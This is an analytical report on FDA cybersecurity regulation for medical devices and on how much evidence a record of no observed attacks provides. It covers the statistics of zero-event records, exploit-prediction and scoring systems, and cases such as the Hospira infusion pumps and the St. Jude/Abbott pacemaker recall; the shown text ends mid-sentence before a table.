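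A clean record helps a manufacturer meet the condition about deaths and serious adverse events. That condition concerns harm, so a manufacturer could still meet it after an attack on its device if no one was seriously hurt. It also covers only harm the manufacturer knows about. Elsewhere in the guidance, FDA acknowledges that devices may be unable to detect an attack and may have to rely on monitoring of the hospital's network, and it recommends building in features that detect attacks and preserve evidence. Without such features, an overdose caused by an intruder could look like a nurse's mistake or a mechanical fault, and the manufacturer could truthfully say it knew of no harm from the vulnerability.

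A manufacturer that meets the conditions does not have to file the report, but it still has to fix the device, perhaps sooner than it otherwise would, because the 30-day and 60-day deadlines both run from the day it learns of the vulnerability. FDA wants each step completed as soon as possible within those limits. The message to customers has to describe the vulnerability and its likely impact, list any compensating controls, and say that the manufacturer is working on a fix or further layers of defence. The interim controls should not create more risk than the vulnerability did, which matters if disconnecting a device means that nurses must copy readings by hand.

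Suppose a researcher tells a manufacturer on 1 March that an attacker could change the dose on one of its pumps over a network. The manufacturer classes the risk as uncontrolled. By 31 March it must warn hospitals and tell them how to reduce the risk, for instance by taking the pumps off the network and programming them by hand. By 30 April it must distribute a tested fix. On 10 April a hospital discovers that an intruder changed the dose on a pump that was still connected, but a nurse noticed before the patient was harmed. The risk was already classed as uncontrolled, the deadlines do not change, and the manufacturer can still qualify for relief under part 806. Part 803, a separate regulation on reporting adverse events, may still require it to report the incident. If the patient had died, the manufacturer would no longer qualify for relief under part 806.

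A presidential order of February 2015 promoted Information Sharing and Analysis Organizations (ISAOs) as places where companies and government agencies could exchange information about attacks and weaknesses. Companies can ask for legal protection for what they share, including exemption from public release and from use in civil litigation. To count as an active participant, a manufacturer must join an ISAO, share information about vulnerabilities, and have documented processes for acting on what it learns from others.

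Whether a manufacturer has to report can depend on its membership in an ISAO. The implant's manufacturer distributed its patch within 60 days and knew of no exploitation, but it had to report to FDA because it did not participate in an ISAO. This condition gives companies a reason to warn each other, which makes sense when the same flawed component may be in several manufacturers' products. Counts of part 806 reports therefore omit uncontrolled vulnerabilities that manufacturers fixed quickly and disclosed through an ISAO.

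### Vulnerabilities found before sale

FDA issued its first final guidance on cybersecurity in premarket applications in 2014, replaced it in September 2023, issued another edition in June 2025, and published the current one on 3 February 2026. According to Morgan Lewis' *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025), the June 2025 edition added FDA's interpretation of section 524B, the statute on cyber devices. The 2026 edition changed much less. DLA Piper's *FDA issues revised cybersecurity premarket submission guidance* (2026) explains that FDA used a procedure for minor changes and technical clarifications. Al-Faruque (2026), in *FDA reissues cybersecurity guidance to align with QMSR*, reports that FDA replaced references to the old quality regulation with references to the new one. The passages on likelihood therefore probably predate the 2026 edition.

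In its guidance, FDA rules out both historical data and modelling as ways to quantify the likelihood of an incident. It calls this approach non-probabilistic and contrasts it with safety risk management under ISO 14971. Before sale, the manufacturer can either assume worst-case exploitability and add suitable safeguards, or justify a more moderate rating that will hold for the whole life of the device. Because the device has no field record yet, that justification has to be based on how it works and where hospitals will use it.

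FDA also recommends some pessimistic assumptions for threat modelling, in which a manufacturer works out how someone might attack a device. For example, the manufacturer would assume that an adversary controls the hospital network and can alter, block or replay any message the device sends or receives. It would then make little sense to argue that nobody has broken into a particular hospital's network yet.

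FDA's remark about penetration testers follows from this concern with the device's whole life. It implies that attackers will later be able to do roughly as much as a successful tester did before sale, or more. FDA's reasons are that new methods of attack weaken existing safeguards, that a manufacturer may eventually be unable to supply patches for a device that hospitals keep using, and that problems may be harder to fix once the device is on the market. But testers have advantages that some attackers lack, such as time alone with the device and perhaps its documentation, so the argument is stronger for network attacks than for attacks that involve taking the device apart.

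FDA wants manufacturers to assess their unresolved software bugs a second time, as possible vulnerabilities, because an attacker can trigger a rare bug on purpose. It warns that a bug otherwise too minor or too rare to fix may need fixing for security reasons.

An attacker could also compromise many networked devices at once. FDA's example is a ward where all the bedside monitors restart together and there are too few staff to watch every patient. A severity scale whose highest level is the death of one patient has no level for harm to many. FDA asks manufacturers to describe how the device and the systems around it would withstand or respond to such an attack, and notes that manufacturers may need to assess these risks differently.

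FDA can refuse a device over a vulnerability without citing an attack. Many devices reach the US market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. FDA describes a submission for software that relays alarms to a central nursing station but lacks the encryption to protect against a recently identified threat. If the manufacturer cannot supply adequate data, FDA would likely find the software not substantially equivalent, because the threat "if exploited" could make the alarms unreliable.

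A manufacturer may leave a known vulnerability to be fixed after the device goes on sale if it judges the current risk acceptable and tells FDA which release will fix it, when that release is due, and whether devices sold in the meantime will get the update. FDA also asks manufacturers to assess each known vulnerability in a device's software components and detail the safeguards against it.

FDA's advice is stricter for vulnerabilities in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. It advises manufacturers to design these out of the device and to keep addressing newly listed ones after the device goes on sale. Once a vulnerability is listed, the manufacturer can no longer argue that leaving it in place is acceptable, but if it isn't listed, the manufacturer still has to make the same assessment as for any other vulnerability.

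### The two timetables in section 524B

Section 524B of the statute, titled *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* in the U.S. Code, requires manufacturers of cyber devices to make updates and patches available after sale on two timetables. They must address "known unacceptable vulnerabilities" on a reasonably justified regular cycle, and "critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks" as soon as possible, outside that cycle. Neither timetable depends on whether anyone has exploited the vulnerability, and the words "could cause" mean that the faster one can apply before anything has gone wrong.

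Congress did not define "uncontrolled risks" in the section. FDA interprets the phrase by referring to its 2016 postmarket guidance, including the examples in it. The manufacturer of a pacemaker with a hardcoded password can therefore use that guidance, which is non-binding, to see what the 2022 law probably requires. A manufacturer may disagree with FDA's interpretation, but it would have to explain why a flaw that closely resembles FDA's example belongs on the slower timetable.

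The terms for the slower timetable are confusing. FDA defines a controlled risk as acceptable, yet it says a "known unacceptable vulnerability" may present only a controlled risk. This probably means that the risk to patients can be acceptable for now even though the manufacturer should not leave the flaw in place indefinitely. A database setting that exposes records without affecting treatment could be an example.

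The law gives no number of days for either timetable. FDA expects the length of the regular cycle to depend largely on risk, so a surgical robot would need more frequent updates than a thermometer that only takes and reports temperatures. FDA adds that an attacker may be able to use a low-risk device to reach others on the same network, which would justify a shorter cycle than the device's own function suggests. The 60-day limit in the 2016 guidance is a natural benchmark for the faster timetable, but it is a condition for relief from reporting, not a statutory deadline. A manufacturer that needs 90 days to validate a difficult fix would lose the relief but might still have acted as soon as possible. If a manufacturer took 60 days over a fix it could have finished in two weeks, it might not have acted as soon as possible, even though it met the 60-day limit.

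Section 524B also applies when a manufacturer makes a relevant submission for a change to an older product. FDA interprets the ability to connect to the internet broadly, so a device with a USB port qualifies even if the manufacturer did not intend it to be connected. When a manufacturer applies to change something unrelated to security, such as a material, FDA still recommends that it disclose any critical vulnerabilities that could cause uncontrolled risks. Section 524B does not cover an older pump with no new submission, so only the 2016 guidance and the general law on unsafe devices apply to it.

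FDA also recommends that manufacturers track the share of identified vulnerabilities they have patched, the time from identifying a vulnerability to patching it, and the time from releasing a patch to having it installed in devices in use. Because patching time is counted from identification, a manufacturer that waited for an attack before starting work would record a longer patching time.

### "Likelihood of exploit" and exploitability

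The 2016 and 2026 guidance documents are not fully consistent. In the introduction to the 2016 text, FDA bases the assessment on the "likelihood of exploit", the impact on the device, and the severity of patient harm. FDA also tells manufacturers there to assess the likelihood of a threat when designing a device. In the 2026 glossary, FDA lists almost the same three elements but replaces "likelihood of exploit" with "exploitability", which matters because an attack can be easy to carry out and still be unlikely.

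Much of the difference is probably loose wording in the 2016 document. Its explanation of the method is about exploitability, and its sample factors measure how hard an attack is. But there is also a real disagreement. In 2016 FDA said the probability of an exploit was very difficult to estimate "in many cases" and offered a default probability of one when data are missing. That left room for manufacturers with good data to use it. The non-probabilistic approach of 2026 removes that option.

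FDA's later position is stronger than it needs to be, because CISA's figures show that it is possible to measure how often attackers use vulnerabilities across software in general. The rate for one model of pump is much harder to measure, and there FDA's scepticism is reasonable. The two documents also cover different situations. A manufacturer preparing an application has no field record for its device, while one that has sold its device for ten years has some record, and the 2016 guidance applies most directly to the second manufacturer.

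Such a manufacturer might cite the words "likelihood of exploit" and argue that ten years without a known attack make the risk controlled. The rest of the 2016 guidance gives this argument little support. The manufacturers of the implant and the class II device could have made the same argument, but in FDA's examples both class the risk as uncontrolled. To class the risk as controlled, a manufacturer would need to show that something about the device or its surroundings makes an attack harder or less harmful, such as the feature that blocked remote firmware downloads or a hospital network that outsiders cannot reach.

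## How much can be inferred from no observed attacks

A manufacturer whose device has gone ten years without a known attack has some evidence that attacks are rare, but FDA gives that evidence almost no weight. A simple statistical calculation shows that a record of zero events can be strong evidence, but that it loses most of its value if attacks go unnoticed.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each device has the same small probability p of being attacked in a year of use, and that an attack on one device has no effect on the others. The probability that n device-years pass without an attack is then (1 − p)^n. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would make such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest value they cannot rule out satisfies

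(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it to surgeons who report operations on more than 30 patients without a complication. The rule gives an upper bound with 95% confidence, and the true rate may be far lower.

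One US recall covered about 465,000 pacemakers. If all of them ran for a year without an attack, the upper bound would be three attacks a year across all the pacemakers, or about 6.5 per million device-years (3/465,000).

Smaller samples prove much less. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a hypothetical new contrast agent, a substance that makes tissues show up on a scan. The old agent causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and doctors have given the new one to 167 patients with no serious reactions. The upper bound on the new agent's rate is 3/167, or 1.8%, which is twelve times the old agent's rate. It would take about 2,000 patients without a reaction to show that the new agent was at least as safe as the old one.

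### Attacks that nobody detects

The calculation so far assumes that someone notices every attack. Let d be the detection rate, the share of real attacks that people notice, recognise as attacks and report. The probability of a recorded attack in one device-year is then p × d, and a clean record limits only that product. The bound on the true rate becomes

p ≈ 3/(n × d)

For 465,000 device-years with no recorded attack, the results are:

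| Detection rate | Upper bound per million device-years | Attacks a year among 465,000 devices |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.5 | 3 |
| 50% | 13 | 6 |
| 10% | 65 | 30 |
| 1% | 645 | 300 |

If only 1% of attacks come to light, a clean record is compatible with about 300 undetected attacks a year.

The detection rate for medical devices is unknown. *A Quantitative Risk Assessment Framework for the Cybersecurity of Networked Medical Devices* (Van Devender and McDonald, 2023) reports that the extent of harm to patients from cyberattacks is also largely unknown, because health care lacks mechanisms for examining it. Experience with other equipment suggests that the detection rate could be low. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), which summarises a year of investigations by Mandiant, Google's incident response business, reports that investigators find few traces on routers and similar network equipment.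 This equipment has little storage and cannot run the usual security tools. Attackers using one malicious program, BRICKSTORM, stayed inside networks for nearly 400 days, while organisations typically keep their logs for 90 days. A pump or a pacemaker is probably no easier to examine, but a company that hosts its own AI model can at least log every request.

The rule of three also leaves out anything the analyst knew beforehand. Winkler and colleagues prefer Bayesian methods, which start from a prior estimate and update it with the data. For the contrast agent, they started from the old agent's rate of 0.15%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the expected rate fell to 0.022% and the upper bound to 0.11%, compared with 1.8% under the rule of three. With zero events, however, the result depends heavily on the prior. When they tried several priors that statisticians regard as neutral, the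 upper bounds ranged from almost zero to 1.8%.

The same method shows how much a record with no observed attacks should change an analyst's estimate of the attack rate. Suppose the analyst's prior knowledge is equivalent to having seen one attack in a million device-years. After another 465,000 device-years with perfect detection and no attacks, the expected rate falls to one attack in 1,465,000 device-years, a drop of about a third. If the detection rate is 1%, the new record counts for only 4,650 device-years, and the expected rate drops by less than 0.5%.

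Using the upper bound as a cautious estimate can backfire, as Winkler and colleagues show. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Her chance of having the disorder was 5.3% using their best estimate of the false-positive rate, but only 1.8% using the rule of three's upper bound, which therefore understated her risk. A hospital could make a similar mistake if it used the upper bound on attacks to decide whether to disconnect its pumps. It would overestimate the benefit of disconnecting them and might accept too many errors by nurses entering doses by hand.

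### How attackers break the assumptions

The derivation treats each device-year as a separate trial, which is reasonable for a mechanical fault such as a sticking valve. But all pacemakers of one model share the same software, so someone who learns to attack one may be able to attack them all. In the extreme case, the whole fleet is a single target and each calendar year is one trial. Ten years without an attack then give n = 10, which is too small for the 3/n shortcut. Solving the original equation gives p = 0.26, so the record would be compatible with a 26% chance each year of an attack on the entire fleet. Real attacks would probably fall between these two cases, since an intruder in one hospital's network may not be able to reach another's.

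The attack rate also changes over time. In *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, Mell and Spring (2025) give several reasons why one observed attack makes more attacks likely. For example, the attack shows that the vulnerability is useful to attackers and reachable outside a laboratory, and attackers have little reason to abandon a tool that works. The first attack can therefore raise the rate, so a period without attacks is weak evidence of how often they would occur after the first one.

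Publication also changes the attack rate. Before a researcher publishes a vulnerability, only people who have found it independently can use it. Suppose the 465,000 pacemakers had been in use for five years before publication, which was three months ago. Only those last three months, or about 116,000 device-years, show how attackers behave once they know about the flaw. Even with perfect detection, the upper bound for that period is about 26 attacks per million device-years, four times the bound from a full year.

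Detection was probably worse before publication too. The documentation for the forecasting system EPSS, which Mell and Spring quote, points out that detection systems report only what someone has programmed them to look for. Nobody can program a system to look for a particular flaw before knowing it exists. On the other hand, publication often comes with a patch, which reduces the number of devices that attackers can exploit.

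### Most vulnerabilities are never seen exploited

Most vulnerabilities have no observed attacks, and most of those continue to have none. Mell and Spring cite a study in which about 5% of published vulnerabilities had been observed in attacks. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 vulnerabilities for which evidence of exploitation first came to light in the first half of 2026, equal to 1.4% of the number published in that period. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells exploitation data.

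Proofs of concept are far more common than attacks. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* found public or working exploit code for 19% of the 21,667 vulnerabilities that the company collected in the first half of 2026. That is about 4,100 vulnerabilities, or 17 times the 239 that the company recorded as exploited in those months. The share depends on what counts as exploit code and where people look for it. Tenable's *Cyber risk lurks in the vulnerability disclosure gaps* put it at 2.6% of 63,862 vulnerabilities from 2024 and 2025. VulnCheck (2026) found exploits for 10,480 of the vulnerabilities numbered in 2025, but AI had generated much of the growth in exploit code, and some of that code was nonfunctional or misleading.

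A vulnerability that attackers use may still affect very few organisations. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* reports that half of all exploited vulnerabilities never appeared in more than 0.02% of organisations.

These figures support the manufacturer with no recorded attacks. Without any other information, the best guess is that nobody will ever be seen exploiting a newly published flaw. But the figures come mostly from business software, which is monitored much better than a pump is.

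#### EPSS

Every day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) uses this kind of evidence to give each known vulnerability in the public CVE list a probability that someone will observe its exploitation within the next 30 days. The model is trained on attacks recorded by a few security companies with large sensor networks, and failed attempts count as exploitation.

The latest version of the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) was due for release on 15 June 2026 and covers more than 318,000 vulnerabilities, according to Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here*. It scored 0.633 on a test of how well it ranks exploited vulnerabilities above the rest, compared with 0.514 for the previous version. Random guessing would score about 0.025, and a perfect model would score 1.

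The developers keep past exploitation out of the model's inputs. When they tried including it, the model learned to give very low scores to vulnerabilities without recorded attacks. They considered this a mistake because their data distinguishes only "exploited" from "we don't know", and the model was treating "we don't know" as "not exploited". A manufacturer that cites having no recorded attacks as proof of safety is treating missing information the same way.

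EPSS can forecast attacks on a flaw with no record of abuse, based on features such as whether an attacker can exploit it remotely. It is probably less reliable for medical devices. Its training data comes from sensors that protect security companies' business customers, and these would be unlikely to detect an attack that happens only inside an infusion pump.

#### KEV

CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue had 1,484 entries at the end of 2025, according to Trend Micro's *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse*, and 1,814 in early December 2026, according to 0dayNews' *CISA KEV Remediation Deadlines*. To be listed, a vulnerability must have evidence of exploitation, a CVE number and an available remedy, and it must affect systems relevant to the US government or critical infrastructure. An exploited device flaw with no patch or workaround would therefore not qualify.

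Other lists of exploited vulnerabilities are much longer than CISA's catalogue. Flashpoint recorded 239 in the first half of 2026 and counted 82 in the catalogue for the same period. Garrity gives a more direct comparison, using decoy computers with real vulnerabilities that VulnCheck runs. In those six months, VulnCheck saw attackers use 61 newly exploited vulnerabilities against the decoys, and CISA had listed only 12 of them, or about 20%. Some of the others may have been outside the catalogue's scope, so 20% is not strictly a detection rate. Even so, a vulnerability's absence from the catalogue is weak evidence that nobody has exploited it.

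Jacobs (2025) reports in *Introducing EPSS Version 4* that around 12,000 vulnerabilities show evidence of exploitation every month, several times the number in CISA's entire catalogue. Part of the gap comes from definitions, since the EPSS data includes failed attempts and perhaps much automated probing.

The catalogue now also affects how much analysis a vulnerability gets. CIS's *Security Stagflation* explains that since April 2026, NIST's National Vulnerability Database has prioritised KEV entries and vulnerabilities in software that the federal government uses or in other critical software. The rest get the lowest priority. A flaw with no recorded attacks may therefore wait longer for the analysis that would help hospitals recognise an attack.

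#### LEV

The Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities metric (LEV), which Mell and Spring proposed at NIST in 2025, estimates the probability that someone has already observed exploitation of a given vulnerability. It combines the vulnerability's past EPSS scores, one for each 30-day window:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − EPSS₁) × (1 − EPSS₂) × … × (1 − EPSSₜ)

If the last window is incomplete, its score is reduced in proportion. As in the rule of three, a vulnerability stays unexploited overall only if it goes unexploited in every window. With a score of 5% in each of ten windows, the chance of that is 0.95^10, or 60%, so the LEV is 40%. In a real example, a flaw in a WordPress plugin scored no higher than 16% in any of 20 windows but had an LEV of 70%.

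Adding up the LEVs for a group of vulnerabilities gives the expected number with observed exploitation. For the 66,125 vulnerabilities published since March 2023, the total was 1,006, or 1.5%. The share was 4.7% for those published since February 2022 and 14.6% for the whole CVE list. Older vulnerabilities have had more time to attract attackers, but the 14.6% is the least reliable of the three figures because older vulnerabilities' scores come from less accurate versions of EPSS, and many are missing years of scores.

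Several hundred vulnerabilities had an LEV of almost 100%, and many of these were missing from the KEV lists that Mell and Spring tested. But LEV's margin of error is unknown because the public data needed to test it does not exist, and if errors in successive EPSS scores are related, multiplying the scores could magnify those errors. LEV also relies on EPSS sensors, which don't detect every attack, so a low LEV for a pump may mean only that nobody was looking for attacks on it.

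### How long the first attack takes

How much a year without attacks is worth depends on when first attacks usually come. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) sorts newly exploited vulnerabilities by the time between publication and the earliest evidence of exploitation:

| First evidence of exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| On or before publication day | 256 (29%) | 116 (23%) |
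| 1 to 31 days after | 80 (9%) | 75 (15%) |
| 32 to 365 days after | 228 (26%) | 156 (32%) |
| 1 to 4 years after | 209 (24%) | 93 (19%) |
| More than 4 years after | 111 (13%) | 55 (11%) |

Of the vulnerabilities first seen exploited in the first half of 2026, 30% had been published more than a year earlier. If a newly published flaw has a 5% chance of ever being seen exploited and follows this pattern, a year with no observed attacks lowers that chance to about 1.5%. This estimate assumes that monitoring is as good as VulnCheck's and that the pattern will hold for newer vulnerabilities.

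Attackers appear to move much faster in CISA's older figures, where 75% of first uses came within 28 days of disclosure, than in VulnCheck's data for 2026, where 39% came within 31 days. This is probably because the two lists cover different products. A third of VulnCheck's new entries were in content management systems, the software behind many websites.

The median time from publication to known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. First attacks between one day and one year after publication numbered 231 in that half-year, compared with 308 in all of 2025. The share of attacks on the day of publication fell, so they did not cause the drop in the median.

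Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives Mandiant's average time to exploit a vulnerability as 63 days in 2018, −1 day in 2024 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. A negative figure means that exploitation began before a patch was available. These figures do not contradict VulnCheck's median of 80 days, because Mandiant measures from the patch and reports a mean, which a few long-running secret attacks can lower considerably. Mandiant's result gives device manufacturers a reason not to assume that attackers will wait for a researcher to publish.

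### AI tools and the cost of an attack

AI tools have greatly increased the number of known vulnerabilities in 2026, while the number of exploited ones has so far grown much more slowly. Garrity found that published vulnerabilities rose 45% in the first half of the year over the previous six months, while newly exploited ones rose 10%. Rapid7 (2026) counted 8,539 new high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities in the second quarter, twice as many as a year earlier, but only about 40 newly exploited ones, roughly the same as before. By late 2026, disclosures had more than tripled during the year and exploitation had not kept pace, according to Empirical Security.

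Garrity also identified 1,061 vulnerabilities found with the help of AI. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is close to the rate for vulnerabilities in general. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its effort to find flaws in widely used software. Of these, 126 had become published CVE entries, and attackers had used one of those entries' vulnerabilities. Garrity concludes that the evidence so far does not justify the alarm about AI-assisted discovery.

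That conclusion depends on a short record. Garrity's counts stop in June 2026, and Garrity acknowledges that first attacks often come more than a year after publication. The finders of the 1,061 vulnerabilities also reported them, so vendors had a chance to fix them. These cases show what happened to flaws that defenders found with AI, but they provide little evidence about flaws that attackers find with AI and keep to themselves. Exploitation had also been rising before this. Rapid7 reported that confirmed exploitation of newly disclosed vulnerabilities in the two top severity bands rose from 71 to 146 in 2025.

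For medical devices, the more important change may be that AI makes vulnerabilities faster and cheaper to find. *AI found widespread IoT vulnerabilities more quickly and cheaply than humans could* (Geller, 2026) describes work by the security company Forescout on embedded software, which is built into equipment. Forescout's researchers used a specialised AI system to find 99 vulnerabilities in 90 hours, and estimated that the same work would have taken nine months without it. The software they examined handles network communication and is common in critical infrastructure.

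A device may have no observed attacks partly because an attack used to take months of skilled work. If that work now takes days, the manufacturer cannot assume that the old attack rate still applies, even if it detected every past attack.

### How scoring systems treat a clean record

Every system for ranking vulnerabilities reflects a decision about how much a lack of known attacks should count, though users may never notice it. A lack of known attacks counts for very little in CVSS, the scoring system that FDA's 2016 guidance gives as an example. The CVSS base score combines how easy a vulnerability is to exploit with the effects on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Van Devender and McDonald note that the base score is not meant to measure risk.

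Versions 3.0 and 3.1 allow an adjustment for the maturity of exploit code. The user multiplies the base score by a factor and rounds up to one decimal place. For a vulnerability with a base score of 9.8, and no other adjustments, the results are:

| Exploit code | Factor | Score |
|---|---|---|
| High maturity | 1.00 | 9.8 |
| Functional | 0.97 | 9.6 |
| Proof of concept | 0.94 | 9.3 |
| Unproven | 0.91 | 9.0 |

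All four scores are in the "critical" band, which starts at 9.0. A vulnerability with no known exploit code loses only 0.8 points, and reliable, automated code is enough for the top grade, even without a real attack.

CVSS 4.0, published in 2023, scores evidence of attacks directly. Its only threat metric, exploit maturity, has the values "attacked", "proof-of-concept" and "unreported". If no value is supplied, the score is calculated as if it were "attacked", much as some device manufacturers set an unknown probability to one. A flaw that anyone can exploit over a network to take complete control of a system, without affecting other systems, scores 9.3 if attackers have used it, 8.9 with only a proof of concept and 8.1 with neither. Evidence of attacks affects the score more than it did in version 3, but a flaw this serious is still rated "high" without it.

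MITRE, a non-profit organisation that does research for the US government, wrote a rubric for applying CVSS 3 to medical devices. FDA qualified the rubric as a development tool in 2020. Users answer questions about clinical use, such as whether altered data could affect a patient's treatment. These questions help address FDA's concern that CVSS was not designed to measure harm to patients. The result is still a CVSS score, so a lack of observed attacks affects it no more than it affects any other CVSS 3 score.

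Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) gives the record much more weight. It replaces the numerical score with a decision tree. In CISA's version, the user first says whether there is active exploitation, a public proof of concept or neither. The user then assesses whether attackers can automate the attack, how much control it gives them, and how it would affect the organisation's mission and the public's well-being. The answers lead to one of four decisions, from "Track" (fix the vulnerability on the normal schedule) to "Act" (fix it as soon as possible). A vulnerability can reach "Act" only if attackers are actively exploiting it.

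Under this tree, a pump with a proven, potentially fatal flaw but no known attacks could get no higher than "Attend", the second most urgent decision. FDA put its example of the implant with a fixed password in the more urgent of its two classes on similar facts.

In June 2026, CISA (2026) issued BOD 26-04, a directive that changed how federal agencies rank patches. Under the earlier directive, BOD 22-01, the KEV catalogue set the deadlines. Agencies now also consider whether the system faces the internet, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much control it would give them. Minimus' *Understanding CISA BOD 26-04* describes this as an SSVC-style decision tree that does not use CVSS scores.

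CyberScoop's *CISA directive orders agencies to prioritize vulnerability patching in a new way* reports that a vulnerability that meets all four criteria must be fixed within three days. At one large agency, only 1% of vulnerabilities fell into this group, and 60% could wait for the next system upgrade. This is a considerable advantage over CVSS for an administrator with thousands of patches to install. Empirical Security calculates that fixing everything with a CVSS score of 7.0 or more would mean fixing over half of all published vulnerabilities.

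The directive also requires agencies, in certain cases, to check whether anyone broke into a system before it was patched. These checks detect more attacks, so a clean result is stronger evidence that no attack occurred than an absence of reports. Device manufacturers could usefully do similar checks, at least for devices that keep logs.

### When a clean record is informative

How much a clean record shows about the past depends on how good detection is and how long the period of exposure was. Suppose a manufacturer thinks there is a 20% chance that attackers used a flaw ten times last year and an 80% chance that they did not use it at all, and nobody reported an attack. If each attack had an independent 50% chance of being detected, the chance of missing all ten is about 1 in 1,000, so the manufacturer can lower its estimate from 20% to about 0.02%. If each attack had only a 1% chance of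 being detected, the chance of missing all ten is 90%, and the estimate falls only to 18%.

The record can be applied to the future only if two more conditions hold. Attackers must have had a motive during the period without observed attacks, because otherwise the record shows only that nobody was interested yet. The effort and money an attack requires must also stay roughly stable. A device can meet the first two conditions and still fail one of these. For example, a perfectly monitored pump might have been too difficult to attack until someone published a tool.

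A flaw in a popular website plugin nearly meets all four conditions. Criminals regularly attack such plugins, security companies run decoys to catch them, and the attacks are already easy to carry out. If no decoy has recorded an attempt a year after publication, a website owner can reasonably give the flaw lower priority. A laboratory exploit for a pacemaker probably fails the detection condition, and there is little evidence about how many people would want to use it. AI tools may also be making the attack easier.

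For most medical devices, FDA is therefore right not to treat an uncontrolled risk as controlled just because no attacks have been observed. A manufacturer that wants the absence of observed attacks to count for more would have to estimate how often attacks are detected, for instance by staging attacks on test devices in a working hospital's network and counting how many the staff notice and report.

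## Device cases in which a laboratory attack came before any reported harm

Between June 2013 and January 2025, FDA issued 18 alerts about cybersecurity flaws in medical devices or in software they rely on. FDA's web page *Cybersecurity*, which lists the alerts, states that the agency knows of no patient injured or killed in any of these cases, and of no one purposely targeting a particular device in clinical use. *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices* (Menon, 2026) rated the vulnerability as high severity in 17 of the 18. FDA's advice nevertheless ranged from replacing a device to using it exactly as before.

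### The 2008 defibrillator study

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart and delivers a shock if the rhythm becomes dangerously fast. Doctors adjust its settings by radio. In 2008, US researchers including the engineer Kevin Fu attacked an ICD on a laboratory bench from a few centimetres away. They read the patient information stored on it, changed its settings and made it deliver a shock. According to *Implantable Smart Technologies (IST)*, the attack required only readily available radio devices and software.

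Nobody knew of such an attack on a patient. The study led to no recall, so there was no fix to pay for, and the researchers did not advise patients to give up their defibrillators. Caution about attacks has still made care less convenient for some patients. A doctor interviewed for *Implantable Smart Technologies (IST)* explained that pacemakers send data to a server but typically do not accept new instructions that way, largely because of security concerns. A patient who needs a different setting therefore has to travel to a clinic.

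### Two Hospira pumps in 2015

In May 2015, FDA issued an alert about Hospira's LifeCare PCA3 and PCA5 infusion pumps after an independent researcher published details of their vulnerabilities. An intruder could change a pump's settings and give a patient too much or too little of a drug. FDA knew of no attacks. Menon reports that the agency recommended a risk assessment and told hospitals to follow Hospira's precautions, such as isolating the pumps from the internet and untrusted networks.

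FDA issued its Symbiq alert that summer. The possible harm was much the same and there were again no known attacks, but this time FDA encouraged hospitals to switch to other pumps. This was probably partly because Hospira had already stopped making the Symbiq for unrelated reasons, so hospitals would soon have needed a replacement.

If a hospital disconnected its Symbiq pumps from the network in the meantime, staff had to update the drug library, which holds the dose limits for each medicine, by hand on every pump. FDA warned that this was laborious and could lead to data entry errors. A hospital with several hundred pumps would have many chances to enter a wrong limit.

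### The pacemaker recall of 2017

The best-documented case began in August 2016, when the investment firm Muddy Waters published a report claiming that attackers could get into heart implants made by St. Jude Medical. According to the report, they could do this through Merlin@home, a bedside transmitter that sends data from the implant to the patient's doctors. Muddy Waters had bet on a fall in St. Jude's share price, so it had a financial reason to publicise the flaw.

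FDA and the Department of Homeland Security opened an investigation, according to SecurityWeek. In January 2017, FDA confirmed vulnerabilities in St. Jude's Merlin transmitter (Fornell, 2017, *FDA Confirms Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of St. Jude's Implantable Cardiac Devices, Merlin Transmitter*). St. Jude, which Abbott had just bought, released a patch that the transmitters could receive in patients' homes.

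FDA's notice about the pacemakers themselves came later, in August 2017. The notice, reproduced in CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*, confirmed that an unauthorised person could use commercially available equipment to change a pacemaker's commands, which could drain the battery quickly or pace the heart wrongly. It covered 465,000 implanted devices in the United States, and ITPro's *Pacemakers get update after security flaw found* reports another 280,000 abroad. According to RAPS, neither Abbott nor FDA knew of any cyberattack on the devices.

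FDA approved new firmware on 23 August 2017, a year after the Muddy Waters report. The firmware makes pacemakers accept communication only from equipment that can show it is authorised. FDA classed the update as a recall, a term that covers corrections to devices that stay in use. Fierce Healthcare's *3 lessons for the FDA following Abbott's cybersecurity recall* describes it as the agency's first recall of this kind. In April 2018, Abbott extended the update to 11 families of defibrillators, as Mulero (2018) reported in *Abbott Extends Cybersecurity Patch to Implantable Defibrillators*.

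FDA and Abbott recommended against removing pacemakers as a precaution. They asked doctors to discuss the update with each patient at the next regular visit and to consider the patient's preference, the age of the device and how much the patient depended on it. The risks of the update help to explain this unhurried response to a flaw that could in principle kill someone.

### What the pacemaker update could cost

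A doctor has to install the firmware in person. The update takes about three minutes, during which the pacemaker runs in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute. If the installation fails, a patient whose heart cannot beat adequately without pacing may be in immediate danger. FDA therefore suggested that doctors consider updating these patients' devices where staff could quickly provide temporary pacing and a replacement pacemaker.

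In 2017 nobody had results for this particular update, so the notice gave malfunction rates from St. Jude's earlier firmware updates. The last column applies those rates to all 465,000 US pacemakers:

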